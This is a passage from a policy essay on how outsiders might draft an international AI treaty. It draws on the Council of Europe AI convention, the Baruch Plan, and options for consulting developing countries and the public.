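| Campaign groups | Full coverage of companies and security agencies, and some outright bans | A duty to assess AI's effects on human rights, and better wording in the official commentary |
| Companies | A narrow definition of AI and no new direct duties | Most of what they wanted |
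| China, India and Russia | They were absent | The right to join a text that others wrote |

Campaigners had focused on the treaty's scope. Their open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, unsuccessfully asked negotiators to cover companies and governments equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security.

Companies, like the campaigners, were outside the drafting group, but this did them no harm. Their attendance fell after July 2023, when a working draft showed that they had little to fear. They could also lobby a government that was taking part in the drafting. In January 2024, two months before the negotiators finished, SIIA, an American software industry association, wrote to the US Secretary of State to recommend strongly against binding standards for private industry (*Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter*, 2024). American officials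 already held that view, partly because Congress had not given them the power to regulate companies' use of AI, so the letter may have changed nothing.

In an unusual split, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments refused because they had just exempted national security from their own AI Act. An AI treaty drafted in advance would also conflict with domestic laws, but its drafters could at least identify those laws beforehand.

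Closed drafting took only about a year once serious talks began in the spring of 2023, but ratification has been slow. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and no other ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. Of the signatories, only the EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles and obligations to companies.

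### Whether outsiders' wording survives

Some people who favour an AI treaty think private drafts are a distraction. They argue that governments usually begin with a shared goal and settle the details by trading concessions, so a text outsiders finish beforehand will not determine what states agree to. The Baruch Plan supports their view. In early 1946 five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, worked out how an international authority could control dangerous nuclear activities. The American negotiator Bernard Baruch took a stricter version of their proposal to the UN. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and agree on controls later, and the plan failed.

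One reply to the legitimacy objection is that negotiators copy available text. This only modestly supports private drafts, because negotiators mostly copy their own governments' treaties. Wilkinson and colleagues largely accept the objection, since they want states involved from the first draft.

The objection is strongest for voting rules, exemptions and cost-sharing, which governments will want to bargain over themselves. It is weaker for definitions and methods of measurement. After Chernobyl, negotiators kept the experts' test for a reportable accident almost unchanged but changed who should receive the warning. Private drafters would therefore do better to define an AI chip or a training run than to design a council. They also have a better claim to settle such technical questions, which depend more on expertise and less on consent.

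### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no company that could train a leading model. Chesterman and Hall argue that these countries still need a say, because AI will reshape their economies, schools and hospitals, and many will otherwise adopt rules made elsewhere. A treaty would also need their help, since companies could move chips and researchers to any country that stayed out.

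The drafters may misjudge what these governments want. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about writing their own rules. They might see a cap on training as a way for rich countries to keep their lead. A draft that offered them only inspections would probably fail, even if its drafters had consulted them carefully on the wording.

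Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions and companies start an international AI agency without waiting for every country or letting the United States and China hold up the process. This could work for safety standards, incident reports and the training of regulators, which are useful even without the two leading powers, but it would not work for a limit on frontier training.

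The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, gives every country a seat. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using it for informal talks. Delegates could, for example, go through an existing draft and mark the articles their governments would reject. They could not usefully discuss the articles on military AI, because the General Assembly limited the Dialogue to civilian uses.

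The UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members come from many countries, reports every year on the evidence without recommending policies. It could also help drafters by estimating how fast algorithms are improving and how many chip clusters a proposed limit would cover. Drafters could then update their numbers from a source that Kenya and China might trust more than an institute in California. The United States might not, since the General Assembly appointed the panel over American objections.

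### Widening the drafting before a crisis

Drafters have more time to consult people now than they will during a crisis. Open comment is the easiest way to start. The Council of Europe consulted the public for about three months in 2021, before negotiations on its AI treaty began, and received 260 responses. Most favoured a binding treaty, but respondents disagreed over whether it should regulate companies directly. Governments were still disputing that question three years later. A consultation can reveal the hardest question early without settling it. Open comment mainly attracts organisations with staff to write replies, so drafters should publish who sent each comment.

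A foundation could test the text more rigorously by paying separate teams of lawyers and engineers in Beijing, New Delhi, Nairobi and Brasília to write complete agreements without seeing one another's work. If all four teams defined a training run in nearly the same way, the definition would be fairly safe to use. The drafting might take a year, and it could leave a minister with four texts and no obvious choice. The teams would need to finish by merging the provisions they agreed on and listing the remaining options side by side.

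Regional reviews involve a harder choice about secrecy. Officials from the African Union or Southeast Asia could say which articles they would reject and what they would want in return for accepting them. But a government that has publicly rejected an article will find it awkward to accept it later, so officials may say little on the record. Reviewers could publish the objections without naming the governments behind them. Outsiders would know less about who wanted what, but officials would probably answer more honestly.

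Citizens' panels are the slowest option and the least likely to impress governments. In 2021 an independent project, the Global Assembly, chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change online, and its conclusions had little visible effect on that year's climate summit. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans, so its conclusions would not carry much weight with the US government. Such panels would be more useful for questions of value than for setting technical limits. They could consider how much risk people will accept in exchange for better medicine, or which existing AI services a treaty should protect.

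Even an open process should keep some details confidential, such as what intelligence agencies can detect and which hidden sites they would probably miss. But this does not justify hiding the duties, the voting rules or the rights of people under inspection. Terms of this kind caused most of the anger over the investment and counterfeiting agreements.

A crisis could begin during the consultation, so drafters should always have a complete version ready, with unresolved objections attached, rather than withhold the text until everyone has replied.

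Even a well-tested draft would need a government to introduce it. Costa Rica introduced the nuclear campaigners' draft long before most states were willing to negotiate, and lost little by doing so. Singapore, which has already raised the idea of a UN convention on AI safety, could similarly submit an AI draft as a discussion document without endorsing its contents.
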